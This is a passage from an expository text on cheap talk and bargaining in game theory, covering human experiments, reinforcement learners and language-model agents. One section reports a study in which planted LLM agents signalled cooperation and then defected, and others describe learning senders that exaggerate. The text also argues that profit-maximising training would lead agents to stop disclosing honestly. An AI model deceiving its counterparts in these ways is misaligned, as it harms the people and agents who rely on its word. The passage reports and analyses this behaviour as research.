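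Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied how announcements before play affect the outcome of games with this structure. Suppose Pat and Chris each name a place at the same moment. If they name the same place, they go there, since neither gains by breaking the agreement. If they name different places, they play the equilibrium they would have played without talking, which is worth 2/3 to each.

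Let *p* be the probability that each names their own favourite. A player who does so gets 2/3 if the other also insists and 2 if the other gives way. A player who names the other's favourite gets 1 if the other insists. If both give way, they have again named different places and get 2/3. In equilibrium the two announcements must be equally good:

(2/3)*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + (2/3)(1 − *p*)

The solution is *p* = 0.8, which gives each player 14/15, or about 0.93. The players agree in the conversation 32% of the time, and when they don't, they sometimes still meet by chance.

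The same equation gives the value of longer conversations. With two rounds, a disagreement in the first round leaves the players with 14/15 instead of 2/3, so they have less reason to give way. Each names their own favourite with probability 16/17, and the value of the conversation is 254/255. More rounds bring the value closer to 1, but never above it.

| Way of choosing | Chance of meeting | Payoff each |
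|---|---|---|
| Silence | 44% | 0.67 |
| One round of announcements | 62% | 0.93 |
| Two rounds | 66% | 0.996 |
| Unlimited rounds | 67% | 1.00 |
| Shared coin flip | 100% | **1.50** |

A player who always gives way and follows the other to their favourite place also gets 1. Matthew Rabin proved in 1994 that in any game with enough rounds of talk, every plausible equilibrium gives each player at least what they would get in the other's favourite Nash equilibrium. In this calculation the players get only that minimum, because arguing uses up the rest of the gain from meeting. If a mediator tosses a coin and announces the place, each gets 1.5 on average.

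Farrell's own example was two firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. He found that announcements bring partial coordination and that even a small conflict of interest prevents full coordination, though the loss is then small. If the favourite place were worth 1.1 instead of 2, unlimited talk would still yield 1 each, and the coin flip would yield only slightly more, 1.05.

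Players who speak at the same moment can use their messages to produce a fair coin toss, so the gap between talk and the coin flip comes from how people argue. Farrell and Rabin don't expect ordinary couples to toss a coin this way, because each partner would rather argue for their own favourite. A designer could build the procedure into two software agents.

Speaking in turn also changes the result. If Pat speaks first and says "I'm going to the opera", Chris's best reply is to go to the opera. They are certain to meet, and their total payoff is 3, as with the coin flip, but Pat gets 2 and Chris gets 1. Language agents take turns in ordinary dialogue, so they may avoid the deadlock as long as the second speaker doesn't start an argument.

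In an experiment that Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross published in 1989, pairs playing a Battle of the Sexes coordinated most often when only one player could speak. They coordinated 95% of the time in that case, compared with 48% when neither could. When both players made simultaneous announcements, the rate was 55% with one round of announcements and 63% with three.

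### Aumann's objection

The players in a stag hunt agree about which equilibrium is better, but Robert Aumann doubted that talking would help them, at least in his version of the game. In that version, each player gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt hare.

Suppose Artemis has decided to hunt hare, the safe choice. If Calliope also hunts hare, Artemis gets 7, but if Calliope goes after the stag, Artemis gets 8. Artemis therefore wants Calliope to hunt stag whatever she plans to do herself, and will say "I'll hunt stag" either way. If Calliope thought beforehand that Artemis was 60% likely to hunt stag, she should still think so after hearing this. She needs to be at least 7/8 sure before stag is worth the risk, so she hunts hare.

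Aumann's objection depends on the safe player getting 8 when her partner hunts stag and only 7 when the partner also plays safe. If she got 7 either way, she would have no reason to deceive her partner. If she got 6 when the partner hunted stag, she would want the partner to know that she planned to play safe, and her message would be self-signalling. Stag hunt experiments use many different payoffs, so some of them do not test Aumann's objection.

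It may also matter whether the speaker has already decided what to do. If Artemis has chosen hare before she speaks, Aumann's reasoning is hard to fault. But if she decides after speaking and expects Calliope to believe her message, she does best to hunt stag, and Calliope can work this out too. Farrell and Rabin accept the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would make it considerably more likely that both hunt stag.

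Farrell and Rabin apply the same reasoning to price-fixing. Two firms compete month after month, and one proposes that both cut output to push up the price. Suppose the proposal means that each will hold back until the other cheats, and then compete as before. If the firms care enough about future profits, this is an equilibrium, so the proposal is self-committing. It isn't self-signalling, because a firm that plans to cheat would also like its rival to hold back for a month. If Aumann were right, such proposals would have no effect. Antitrust law forbids competitors to talk about prices in this way, and Farrell and Rabin think experiments and common sense generally support the law.

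### Stag hunts with people

In a study published in 1992, Cooper and three colleagues ran a stag hunt with and without messages. The safe move paid 800 points whatever the partner did. The risky move paid 1,000 if both players chose it and 0 otherwise, so it was worth choosing only if the partner was at least 80% likely to do the same. Players faced changing, anonymous partners. In the later rounds, pairs that couldn't send messages never reached the better equilibrium, in which both chose the risky move. When one player could announce a move, 53% of pairs reached it, and when both could, 91% did.

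One-way talk worked better in the Battle of the Sexes, and two-way talk worked better in the stag hunt. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players have to settle who gives way, which is easier when only one of them can speak. In the stag hunt, each player needs reassurance that the other will hunt stag, and one-way talk gives the sender none.

The safe move paid 800 whatever the partner did, so a player who meant to play safe had nothing to gain from lying. These results show that talk can overcome fear of a bad outcome, but they do not test Aumann's objection. Clark, Kay and Sefton tested it with the two stag hunts that subjects played similarly when they could not send messages. Messages moved play towards the better equilibrium in both games, but they helped less in the game with Aumann's payoffs, where a player who plays safe gains if the partner takes the risk.

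Charness used one-way written messages and varied whether senders wrote them before or after choosing a move. When the message came first, a proposal to play stag led to stag 94% of the time, compared with about a third of the time without communication. If senders keep their word that often, a receiver in Aumann's game should believe them, since stag then yields 8.46 on average and hare 7.94. Messages were less credible when senders chose their move first. This fits the idea that a person who hasn't decided yet can persuade both her listener and herself to cooperate.

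These experiments suggest that Aumann identified a real weakness in such messages but overestimated its effect, because people lie less than his argument assumes. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* found that players' messages were correlated with their later moves, and that receivers took this into account when choosing their own. A language agent trained on human writing may have picked up the same habit of honesty, but a policy trained only on its own payoff would start without it.

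Talk helps less if only one player stands to gain. In *Communication in stag hunt games*, Agranov (2024) varied how evenly the players shared the benefits. Communication improved efficiency when both players preferred the better equilibrium, but otherwise had a limited effect, whether one player or both announced their intentions.

Larger groups are harder to coordinate because one doubter can spoil the outcome for everyone. Results from pairs do not always hold for larger groups, although part of the difference comes from whether the experimenter keeps a group together or reshuffles it after each round. Experimenters have let all nine members of a group announce a number before playing a game with several equilibria, some better for everyone than others. The groups often settled quickly on the best equilibrium.

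### One word between language agents

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2026) tested language agents in a four-player stag hunt. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10. If anyone hunts hare, the stag hunters get 0 and each hare hunter gets 3. If each of the other three players independently hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag yields 10*p*³ on average, which is more than the 3 from hunting hare only if *p* is above about 0.67. In one condition, each agent first broadcast a single word of its choice to the group.

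Each group had four players, Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. They never hunted stag without the channel, but the reported cooperation rate rose to 48.3% when they had it. The agents soon converged on the word "stag", which made up 73% of messages in the cooperative rounds. Words such as "together" worked less well, apparently because they did not name a move.

The true rate with messages may be much higher than reported. Madmoun and Lahlou also ran groups of two pairs from the same model family. With messages, these groups cooperated 50.0% of the time according to the table, but 100% according to the text, which also reports a score of 30 points per agent over three rounds. An agent can score 30 only if all four hunt stag in every round, so the table must be wrong, perhaps because it counts a message and a move as two actions. If the same error affects the mixed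 groups, their rate was close to 97%.

Without a communication channel, the paired groups cooperated 52.2% of the time. Models from one family may lean towards the same choice, which would work like a focal point. A test with copies of a single model could therefore overstate how well agents from different companies would do without communicating.

Some of the effect may come from the instructions. In the communication condition, the prompt told each agent to send a message that would help it coordinate with the others. The prompt in the no-communication condition had no such sentence, and an agent that has read and reasoned about coordination may be more inclined to hunt stag even if its message is never delivered. The game also made honest communication easy, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do and so has no reason to lie.

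Agents with a reason to lie can do serious damage, and so can a faulty agent among honest ones. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) ran 720 trials of a four-player stag hunt with models from six families, and planted agents that signalled cooperation and then defected. The other agents noticed within one round, yet a substantial fraction of them kept cooperating. With Madmoun and Lahlou's payoffs, an agent that kept cooperating would get 0 in every round instead of the 3 it could get by hunting hare.

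### Stable play and better play

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) measured how often agents change their move from one round to the next. It tested four small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in four two-player games: the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma, Snowdrift (which has the same structure as Chicken) and Harmony, in which cooperating is best whatever the partner does. The prompts described each game in six ways, for example as a business decision or a matter between friends, giving 96 combinations of model, game and description. For each combination, 100 pairs played ten rounds without communicating, and another 100 pairs exchanged one-sentence messages before every round.

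Across the 96 combinations, agents switched moves an average of 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. After correction for the number of tests, messages reduced switching in 71 combinations and increased it in five. All five increases involved Gemma or Falcon in games that the prompt described in social or team terms.

Agents that switch actions less often have not necessarily reached a better equilibrium. In this stag hunt, both players get 5 if they cooperate and 1 if they play safe. A lone cooperator gets 0 and its partner gets 3. Suppose two agents alternate between both cooperating and both playing safe. They switch every round and average 3 each. If a conversation persuades them to play safe in every round, their switching rate falls from 100% to zero and their average payoff falls from 3 to 1. A pair that always cooperates would get the same perfect score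 for switching but earn 5 each.

Depending on the game, messages raised payoffs by 0.40 to 1.04 points per agent per round, and the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated rose by 26 to 30 percentage points.

It is less clear that the agents gained by choosing a better equilibrium. Harmony has only one equilibrium, yet messages reduced switching there by 43.5 points, more than in the stag hunt. Without messages, both agents alternated perfectly between cooperating and defecting in 591 of Qwen's 600 Harmony games, although cooperating always gave a higher payoff. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may tend to avoid repeating the last action they wrote. If so, much of the benefit came from disrupting a tendency that a solver would not have. Two models also account for most of the average effect, as the stag hunt figures illustrate.

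| Switching in the stag hunt | Silent | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.3% | 10.1% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 80.5% | 14.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.7% | 11.5% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 25.1% | 24.6% |

Lorè and colleagues also tested whether the content of the messages mattered. They took recorded games, replaced the partner's latest message with other text and recalculated how likely the model was to switch. For Qwen, the real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message, and unrelated filler text reduced it by 7.4. For Falcon, the figures were 4.4 and 4.8, so filler reduced switching about as much as the real message. These figures cover only the immediate effect of a single message, and earlier messages may also have shaped the games. Even so, some of the benefit of a communication channel may come simply from having more text in the prompt.

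### Learners that never send a message

Two learners that start Aumann's stag hunt with random moves gradually come to choose hare and get 7 each. In 2018 Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer showed that learners are more likely to reach the better equilibrium if at least one is prosocial, meaning that its reward includes its partner's payoff. Being prosocial could also raise that learner's own payoff in the long run.

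With Aumann's numbers, a learner that values the sum of both payoffs gets 18 if both hunt stag, 14 if both hunt hare and 8 if they do different things. If its partner hunts stag with probability *p*, stag yields 18*p* + 8(1 − *p*) and hare yields 8*p* + 14(1 − *p*). Stag is better once *p* exceeds 3/8, whereas a selfish learner needs *p* to exceed 7/8. Two prosocial learners that start at random therefore both move towards stag. If only one is prosocial, the result depends on how fast each one learns, because the selfish partner starts moving towards hare at once. If its probability of hunting stag falls below 3/8 before the prosocial learner's has risen above 7/8, both end up hunting hare.

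Selfish learners sometimes reach the best equilibrium too. *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, studies two agents that play a stag hunt repeatedly without knowing the payoffs. They coordinate on stag, the best outcome, when they learn slowly and are prone to mistakes. This is probably because both occasionally try stag by mistake in the same round, and slow learners don't abandon it after one failure. Other kinds of noisy learning tend to lead to the safe equilibrium, so the result probably depends on the learning rule.

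Madmoun and Lahlou had language agents play a series of games, and after each one Claude Opus 4.1 summarised what had happened and added written advice to the agents' prompts. In the final game, in which players paid into a common pot and could punish each other, agents with the full series of lessons earned 27.4% less than agents with none. When the experimenters replaced the advice with empty phrases such as "consider your options carefully", payoffs rose from 153.6 to 251.1, above the 211.7 of agents with no preparation. The early games were short prisoner's dilemmas, and the agents had concluded from them that cooperation was hopeless. The result suggests that badly chosen lessons can do harm, but it cannot show that talk beats learning, because the agents with the one-word channel played a different game, a stag hunt, and the lessons were text in a prompt rather than the product of reinforcement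 learning.

Judging by the payoffs, simple learners would have needed help reaching the better equilibrium in only one of the two language-agent experiments. In Lorè and colleagues' stag hunt, cooperating is worthwhile if the partner is at least one-third likely to cooperate. Two learners that start with random moves each cooperate half the time, so cooperating yields 2.5 on average and playing safe yields 2. Both should drift to the better equilibrium and earn 5 each without a message. In Madmoun and Lahlou's four-player game, stag yields an average of 1.25 under random play and hare yields 3, so the same learners would settle on hare.

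## Private information and what an interested speaker can convey

In most negotiations, a planner would have to get each side's private information from that side, which may gain by misstating it. The case against talk leaves out this problem because it assumes that whoever computes the plan knows the whole game. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a speaker with a stake in the listener's decision can convey by cheap talk.

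### A biased adviser

In Crawford and Sobel's model, a sender knows a number *x* and sends a message about it to a receiver, who then chooses an action *y*. Suppose *x* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants the action to match the number and receives a payoff of −(*y* − *x*)². The sender wants the action to be higher than the number by a small bias *b* and gets −(*y* − *x* − *b*)². For example, the receiver could be an investor deciding what share of her savings to put into a firm, and the sender an analyst whose bank wants the firm's business. If the right share for her is 50% and the bias is 1/20, the analyst wants her to put in 55%.

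The sender cannot convey the exact number. If the receiver believed whatever she heard, a sender who saw 0.50 would say 0.55. A receiver who expected this would subtract 0.05, so the sender would say 0.60, and so on without end.

A vaguer message can work. Suppose the sender says only which of several intervals *x* lies in. The receiver then chooses the midpoint of that interval. The sender must have no reason to name a neighbouring interval instead, which means that when *x* falls exactly on a cut point, the sender is indifferent between the two intervals that meet there. Its ideal action, the cut point plus *b*, must therefore be halfway between their midpoints. For cut points *t*₀, *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, this gives

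*t*ᵢ + *b* = ½ × [(*t*ᵢ₋₁ + *t*ᵢ)/2 + (*t*ᵢ + *t*ᵢ₊₁)/2]

which rearranges to

*t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*ᵢ = (*t*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ₋₁) + 4*b*

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4*b*, which here is 1/5. If there are three and the first has length *d*, the lengths add up to 3*d* + 3/5 = 1, so *d* = 2/15 and the cut points are 2/15 and 7/15. Four intervals would require 4*d* + 6/5 = 1, which makes *d* negative, so the sender can use at most three. As a check, a sender who sees 2/15 would most like an action of about 0.183, which is halfway between the actions for the two adjacent intervals, 1/15 and 3/10.

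| Number of intervals | Cut points | Receiver's actions | Reduction in the receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | none | 1/2 | 0% |
| 2 | 2/5 | 1/5, 7/10 | 72% |
| 3 | 2/15, 7/15 | 1/15, 3/10, 11/15 | **81%** |

The intervals are longest at the top because the sender exaggerates upward. A low report goes against the sender's interest, so it can be more precise. As the bias grows, the sender can convey less information. With *b* = 1/10 there are at most two intervals and the reduction is 63%, and once *b* reaches 1/4 only babbling is left.

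The vagueness also makes the sender worse off. Its average loss is 0.0184 in the three-interval equilibrium, but would be only 0.0025 if it could commit to telling the truth. Arguing well doesn't help the sender, because a rational receiver takes any message to mean one of the three intervals. This limit assumes the sender sends a single message, unlike in the long conversations that Aumann and Hart studied.

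People convey more private information than equilibrium theory predicts. In an experiment published in 2010 by Joseph Wang, Michael Spezio and Colin Camerer, the sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and sent a number from 1 to 5, and the receiver chose an action from the same range. The sender's ideal action exceeded the true number by a bias of 0, 1 or 2, depending on the condition. With a bias of 2, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information and the receiver always chooses 3. Crawford reports that the messages were nevertheless strongly correlated with the truth, though exaggerated, and that receivers trusted them more than they should have. As the theory predicts, messages were more informative when the bias was smaller.

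Crawford attributes this to shallow reasoning. Some senders expect the receiver to take them at their word, so they add the bias to the true number. Some receivers expect this and subtract the bias. Warier senders expect the subtraction and add twice the bias. Few people reason much further than this, so the messages still depend on the true number. The experiment also showed some signs that people dislike lying, but Crawford thinks shallow reasoning explains the data better.

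The same credulity is dangerous when interests are directly opposed. In a zero-sum game, any information the receiver could use would hurt the sender, so in equilibrium the sender's messages convey nothing useful and the receiver ignores them. Yet before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies faked preparations for an invasion at Calais and fooled the Germans. A receiver in such a game is safer with a solver's strategy, which ignores messages.

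### Why good deals fail

In bargaining, both sides usually have private information they want to hide. In a double auction, a buyer submits a bid and a seller simultaneously submits an ask. They trade at the price halfway between if the bid is at least as high as the ask, and otherwise don't trade. Suppose the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each side knows only its own number. If both were honest, every pair with *v* above *c* would trade. But a buyer who bids below her value pays less when the trade goes through.

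Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium of this game in 1983 in which the bid and the ask each rise in a straight line with the trader's own number. Suppose the seller's asks are spread evenly upwards from a lowest ask *A*, and the buyer considers raising her bid *p* slightly. She would gain trades with sellers who ask just above *p*, each worth *v* − *p* to her. She would also pay half of the increase in every trade she already makes, and the number of those is proportional to *p* − *A*. At the best bid the two effects balance:

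*v* − *p* = (*p* − *A*)/2, so *p* = (2*v* + *A*)/3

The seller's problem is the mirror image. If the highest bid is *B*, the best ask is (2*c* + *B*)/3. A seller with zero cost makes the lowest ask, so *A* = *B*/3. A buyer with a value of 1 makes the highest bid, so *B* = (2 + *A*)/3. The solution is *A* = 1/4 and *B* = 3/4:

- The buyer bids (2/3)*v* + 1/12.
- The seller asks (2/3)*c* + 1/4.

The bid reaches the ask only if *v* − *c* is at least 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.6 and a seller with a cost of 0.4 could share a gain of 0.2, but she bids 0.48 and he asks 0.52, so they do not trade.

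The gain from a trade is *g* = *v* − *c*, which has density 1 − *g* between 0 and 1. Integrating *g*(1 − *g*) from 0 to 1 gives the possible gains, an average of 1/6 per pair. Integrating from 1/4 to 1 gives the realised gains, 9/64. Joint efficiency, the share of possible gains that the traders capture, is therefore 27/32, or about 84%. Only 56% of the pairs who could gain from trading do so, but the deals they miss are those with gains below 1/4.

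Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the same year that no procedure can do better in this case if the traders are strategic, no one has to trade at a loss and no outsider pays a subsidy. Their result covers auctions, arbitration, mediators and conversations of any length. By the revelation principle, it is enough to consider procedures in which both sides report honestly, and giving them a reason to do so means forgoing some trades that would benefit both.

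1. A buyer can always pretend that her value is slightly lower than it is. She would then trade as often, and on the same terms, as a buyer who really had the lower value, but each trade would be worth a little more to her. To keep her honest, the procedure must let buyers with higher values earn more.
2. Letting a buyer with value *v* trade therefore raises the profit owed to every buyer with a higher value. They make up a share 1 − *v* of all buyers. In the same way, letting a seller with cost *c* trade raises the profit owed to the share *c* of sellers with lower costs.
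3. On average, then, each trade creates a gain of *v* − *c* and requires profits of at least 1 − *v* + *c*, which is 1 minus the gain. The gains can cover the profits only if the average gain per trade is at least 1/2.
4. If every pair with *v* above *c* traded, the average gain would be only 1/3. Some trades have to go, and the cheapest to give up are those with the smallest gains. If only pairs with a gain of at least *g* trade, the average gain is *g* + (1 − *g*)/3. This reaches 1/2 when *g* = 1/4.

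Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium has the same cut-off, so it reaches the ceiling. A solver acting as a perfect mediator cannot exceed it either, because it lacks honest information, which more computing power would not provide.

Traders can still end up well below the ceiling, because the double auction has many other equilibria. In one of them, everyone who would gain from trading at 1/2 submits 1/2 and everyone else stays out, which captures 75% of the possible gains. In another, the buyer always bids 0, the seller always asks 1, and nobody trades. Talk could help traders avoid such equilibria, but people seem to avoid them without talking. *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players* (Possajennikov and Saran, 2018) reviews four experiments in which silent bidding typically fits the straight-line equilibrium.

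### Equilibria that exist only with talk

Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons argued in 1989 that cheap talk can matter in bargaining. In *Pre-play communication in two-person sealed-bid double auctions* (1989), Matthews and Postlewaite studied which outcomes become possible when the buyer and seller can talk without a mediator before bidding. As a simple example, suppose the seller's cost is 10 or 80 and the buyer's value is 50 or 90, all equally likely. Every pair can gain from trading except a seller with a cost of 80 and a buyer with a value of 50.

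Silent bidders cannot complete all the good deals. To trade with the high-cost seller, the buyer who values the item at 90 has to bid at least 80. The low-cost seller can ask at most 50 without losing the buyer who values the item at 50. A bid of 80 therefore means paying 65 when the seller has the low cost. That bid earns the buyer 17.5 on average, while a bid of 50, which rules out trade with the high-cost seller, earns 20. The buyer therefore bids 50 and never trades with the high-cost seller, even though the item is worth 90 to the buyer and costs that seller only 80. The best silent equilibrium in pure strategies captures 120 of every 130 points of possible gain, or 92%.

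Now let both announce their numbers first, and then submit the price that the table gives for the pair of announcements.

| | Buyer announces 90 | Buyer announces 50 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller announces 10** | 50 | 48 |
| **Seller announces 80** | 82 | no trade |

If the other side is honest, a buyer with a value of 90 earns 24 on average by telling the truth and 21 by claiming a value of 50. A seller with a cost of 10 earns 39 by telling the truth and 36 by claiming a cost of 80. The other two types gain nothing by lying. Once both sides know the price, neither can do better than to submit it. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and trade takes place whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost.

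Talk helps here because the traders can base their bids on what they have heard. The price between the low-cost seller and the high-value buyer no longer has to be the midpoint of bids that each made without knowing whom they faced. The announcements are credible because a buyer who admits to a high value pays more on some deals but gets deals that she would otherwise lose.

Talk before bidding also creates new equilibria when the buyer's and seller's private values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, but none of them can achieve more than 27/32 of the possible gains from trade. This limit holds because Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof covers any trading procedure, including a conversation followed by bids.

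### People who talk beat the ceiling

In experiments with evenly spread values, bargainers have repeatedly exceeded the ceiling of 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains. Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, found that buyers and sellers who communicated before a double auction exceeded the efficiency of every equilibrium, especially when they talked face to face. McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman (2003), in *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining with Communication*, had pairs talk face to face, exchange written messages or bid without communicating. Pairs who could communicate captured 98% of the possible gains. Roy Radner and Andrew Schotter reported a similar pattern in 1989, when face-to-face bargainers captured over 99%, compared with 92% in an equivalent anonymous condition.

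The theorem is true, so these people must have broken one of its assumptions, most likely that everyone misstates their valuation whenever they would gain from it. Valley and colleagues trace the extra gains to pairs who settled on a single price that reflected both sides' valuations. McGinn and colleagues point to disclosure and reciprocity, in which one person reveals their valuation and the other does the same.

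If every pair agreed on a price of 1/2, they would capture 75% of the gains, less than silent bidders do in the straight-line equilibrium. A single fixed price therefore can't explain the result. The price must vary with the two valuations, so each side must have revealed something true about its own. Traders are tempted to cheat when they state their valuations. Once they have agreed on a price, they have little reason to depart from it, since a buyer who bids less just loses the deal.

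In some of their sessions, Possajennikov and Saran had pairs of buyers and sellers talk face to face before bidding, and recorded what they said. Sellers had costs of 10 or 70, and buyers had values of 30 or 90. Traders with a cost of 70 or a value of 30 have little reason to lie, and 94% of them stated it truthfully. Traders with a cost of 10 or a value of 90 have a reason to claim the higher cost or the lower value. Of these, 56% told the truth, 36% lied and the rest were unclear. When the stated value was above the stated cost, 89% of pairs agreed on one price, nearly always halfway between the two numbers, and in 86% of those cases both kept to it.

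Without communication, only about 7% of the traders with a cost of 10 or a value of 90 submitted their true number. People are evidently far more honest in conversation than in their bids. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* found that people kept shading their bids even when the rules made honest bidding the best choice whatever the other side did. Meeting honest partners doesn't stop this. In some of Possajennikov and Saran's silent sessions, a computer that always bid its true number sometimes replaced a human partner, but pairs of human traders were no more efficient in those sessions than in the others.

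Traders may be honest in conversation partly because lying can lose them a deal. Suppose pairs split the difference between their stated numbers and walk away if the numbers leave no room for a deal. Against an honest seller, a buyer with a value of 90 earns 25 on average by telling the truth and 35 by claiming 30. But if low-cost sellers also lie, two liars can lose a deal worth 80. Honesty and lying earn the same when half of the traders with something to hide tell the truth, which is close to the observed rate of 56%. Self-interest alone does not explain how well the pairs did, though. If half of those traders lied and every apparent impasse were final, joint efficiency would be 67%. The pairs who talked reached 88%, so many of them must have backed down from a bluff instead of losing the deal.

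The 88% is still a reason not to expect too much of conversation. With these costs and values, an equilibrium without any talk captures all of the gains, and people fell short of it even when they talked, mainly because of lies that led to an impasse.

A few honest people can also change how everyone else behaves. *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining* (Saran, 2009) adds to the standard model a small proportion of traders who always reveal their true numbers and say they are keen to trade. Strategic traders use the conversation to signal a tougher position, which pushes the honest traders into accepting worse terms. The strategic traders also exaggerate less, because too large a lie could lose them a profitable deal with an honest partner. Any proportion of honest traders, however small, raises equilibrium efficiency above the ceiling. The mechanism fits the experiments, but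 part of the improvement comes at the honest traders' expense.

A software agent that honestly discloses its value can lose profit to a dishonest one. Suppose a buyer with a value of 0.8 discloses it and offers to split the difference with a seller whose cost is 0.2. If the seller is honest too, they trade at 0.5 and gain 0.3 each. If the seller claims a cost of 0.6, the price is 0.7, and the buyer gains 0.1 while the seller gains 0.5. Joint efficiency is 100% in both cases, so it does not show that the buyer was exploited. Training a language agent to maximise its own profit would give it a reason to stop disclosing its value.

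### Bargaining outside the laboratory

On 23 May 2016, eBay Germany began to let people haggling on its desktop site attach a message to a price offer, while users of its mobile app still could not. In *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) used this difference to estimate how messages affected real buyers and sellers. About 44% of bargaining sessions ended in a sale. Using messages made bargainers eight percentage points more likely to trade, which cut the rate of breakdown by 14%. The effect grew over the first four weeks, and sellers changed what they wrote as they gained experience, so practice seems to matter even for people who already share a language.

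The ceiling may also explain less of real bargaining failure than the theory suggests. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* examined about 265,000 negotiations over wholesale used cars. Between 17% and 24% of pairs failed to trade although both could have gained. The best outcome possible with private information was close to the best possible without it, and actual bargaining fell short of both. In such a market, talk or a better-computed procedure could recover a good deal of value even if traders were no more honest than the theory assumes.

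Crawford argues that free conversation works much better than choosing from a fixed list of messages, and he cites the bargaining experiments among his evidence. He regards the reason as an open puzzle, because players have to actually hold the conversation in practice, even though in theory they could imagine any conversation they might have and act on its conclusion.

### Learners that develop their own code

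Agents can learn to send informative messages without natural language. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, put a reinforcement learner in the role of Crawford and Sobel's sender. Their motivating example is a rental platform that suggests prices to its hosts. In the simulations, *x* takes one of 21 evenly spaced values, and the sender chooses from 21 messages with no built-in meaning.

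The sender uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table of estimated payoffs, with one entry for each combination of state and message. After each round it moves the relevant entry a little towards the payoff it just received. It mostly sends the message with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries one at random. In the main model, the receiver knows the sender's current policy and always makes the best response to it, but does not try to influence what the sender learns. In an extension, the receiver also learns, but faster than the sender, and the results hold.

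With no bias, informative messages emerge even if the sender starts by babbling. Suppose the sender happens to use one message slightly more often when *x* is 0.9. The receiver responds to that message with a slightly higher action, which raises the sender's payoff when *x* is 0.9 and lowers it when *x* is 0.1. The sender therefore uses the message more in the first case and less in the second, and the difference grows.

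Calvano and colleagues prove that when learning settles, the code must be highly informative. The middle state gets its own message. The sender may group other states together, but the sizes of neighbouring groups can differ by at most one. With 21 states, the worst case has groups of one, two, three and four states on each side of the middle. Even this code removes 98% of the loss from babbling (sending uninformative messages), and the minimum rises towards 100% as the number of states grows. In 1,000 simulated runs that started from babbling, the reduction ranged from 98.0% to 99.5%.

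None of the runs reached 100%, even when the sender started with a perfect code. Because the sender sometimes tries messages at random, the receiver discounts them and moves its action towards the average. The sender then does better by exaggerating, and states near each end of the range get lumped together. Reducing the randomness very slowly nearly always fixes this. Other learning rules may do worse. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Christina Pawlowitsch showing that an evolutionary process can get stuck on a poor code even when both sides want the same thing.

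With a bias above 1/40 in this version of the game, the sender never settles on any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, it sends the same message for a group of the highest states. For each state below that group, it keeps switching to messages used for higher states, because it gains when the receiver thinks that *x* is higher. Eventually the message for the lowest states is almost unused. The receiver then treats that message as uninformative and responds with an average action, so the sender starts using it for states near the middle, and the cycle continues.

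Although the code never stops changing, both sender and receiver earned more on average than in the best equilibrium. The best equilibrium is a modest standard at such large biases. In the version where *x* can be any number from 0 to 1, it removes 63% of the babbling loss at a bias of 0.1 and only 27% at 0.2. The result comes from simulations at two bias levels, and Calvano and colleagues have not proved that it holds in general. Still, on this evidence a platform would earn more by letting the learner run than by solving for the best equilibrium and playing it.

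This is probably because the sender exploits its information slowly. A fully rational sender would take every chance to mislead, and the receiver would stop listening. The learning sender corrects one table entry at a time, and the receiver has already adjusted by the time an exaggeration spreads. This slowness works like a partial commitment to honesty, which Crawford and Sobel's sender would benefit from but cannot make. Reducing random exploration more slowly helps when there is no bias, but eventually lowers the sender's payoff when there is one. A designer who does not know whether the two sides' interests conflict therefore has no setting that is right for both cases.

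The advantage also depends on the receiver adapting at least as quickly as the sender. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that if the receiver learned more slowly, the messages could become more and more extreme or collapse into babbling. In 2023, Daniele Condorelli and Massimiliano Furlan simulated games in which both sides were reinforcement learners, and Calvano and colleagues report that these simulations also showed substantial information transmission. Messages can therefore be informative even if the receiver does not instantly choose the best response, though payoffs above the best equilibrium may require it to do so.

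Outsiders can understand some learned codes. Calvano and colleagues also ran versions in which some receivers took messages at face value, or in which the sender received a small penalty for using a message non-literally. The same patterns of communication appeared, and the learner came to use the literal meanings. A human or language agent that already knew those meanings would find such a code easier to follow than one built from arbitrary symbols.

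## Bargaining agents measured against one another

Once a buyer and a seller agree to trade a single item, the price only divides a fixed gain between them. If two agents are dividing several items, the split also affects the total gain, because each agent can give up what it values least for what it values most. To do that, they have to learn something about each other's values, from what the other says or from the offers it makes. Researchers have used this kind of bargaining to test language agents against learned policies in the same game.

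### Dividing several items

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues had two players divide a small collection of books, hats and balls. Each player had private point values for the items, and the whole collection was worth 10 points to each player. Suppose there are two of each item, and Ana and Ben value them as follows.

| | Each book | Each hat | Each ball | Whole collection |
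|---|---|---|---|---|
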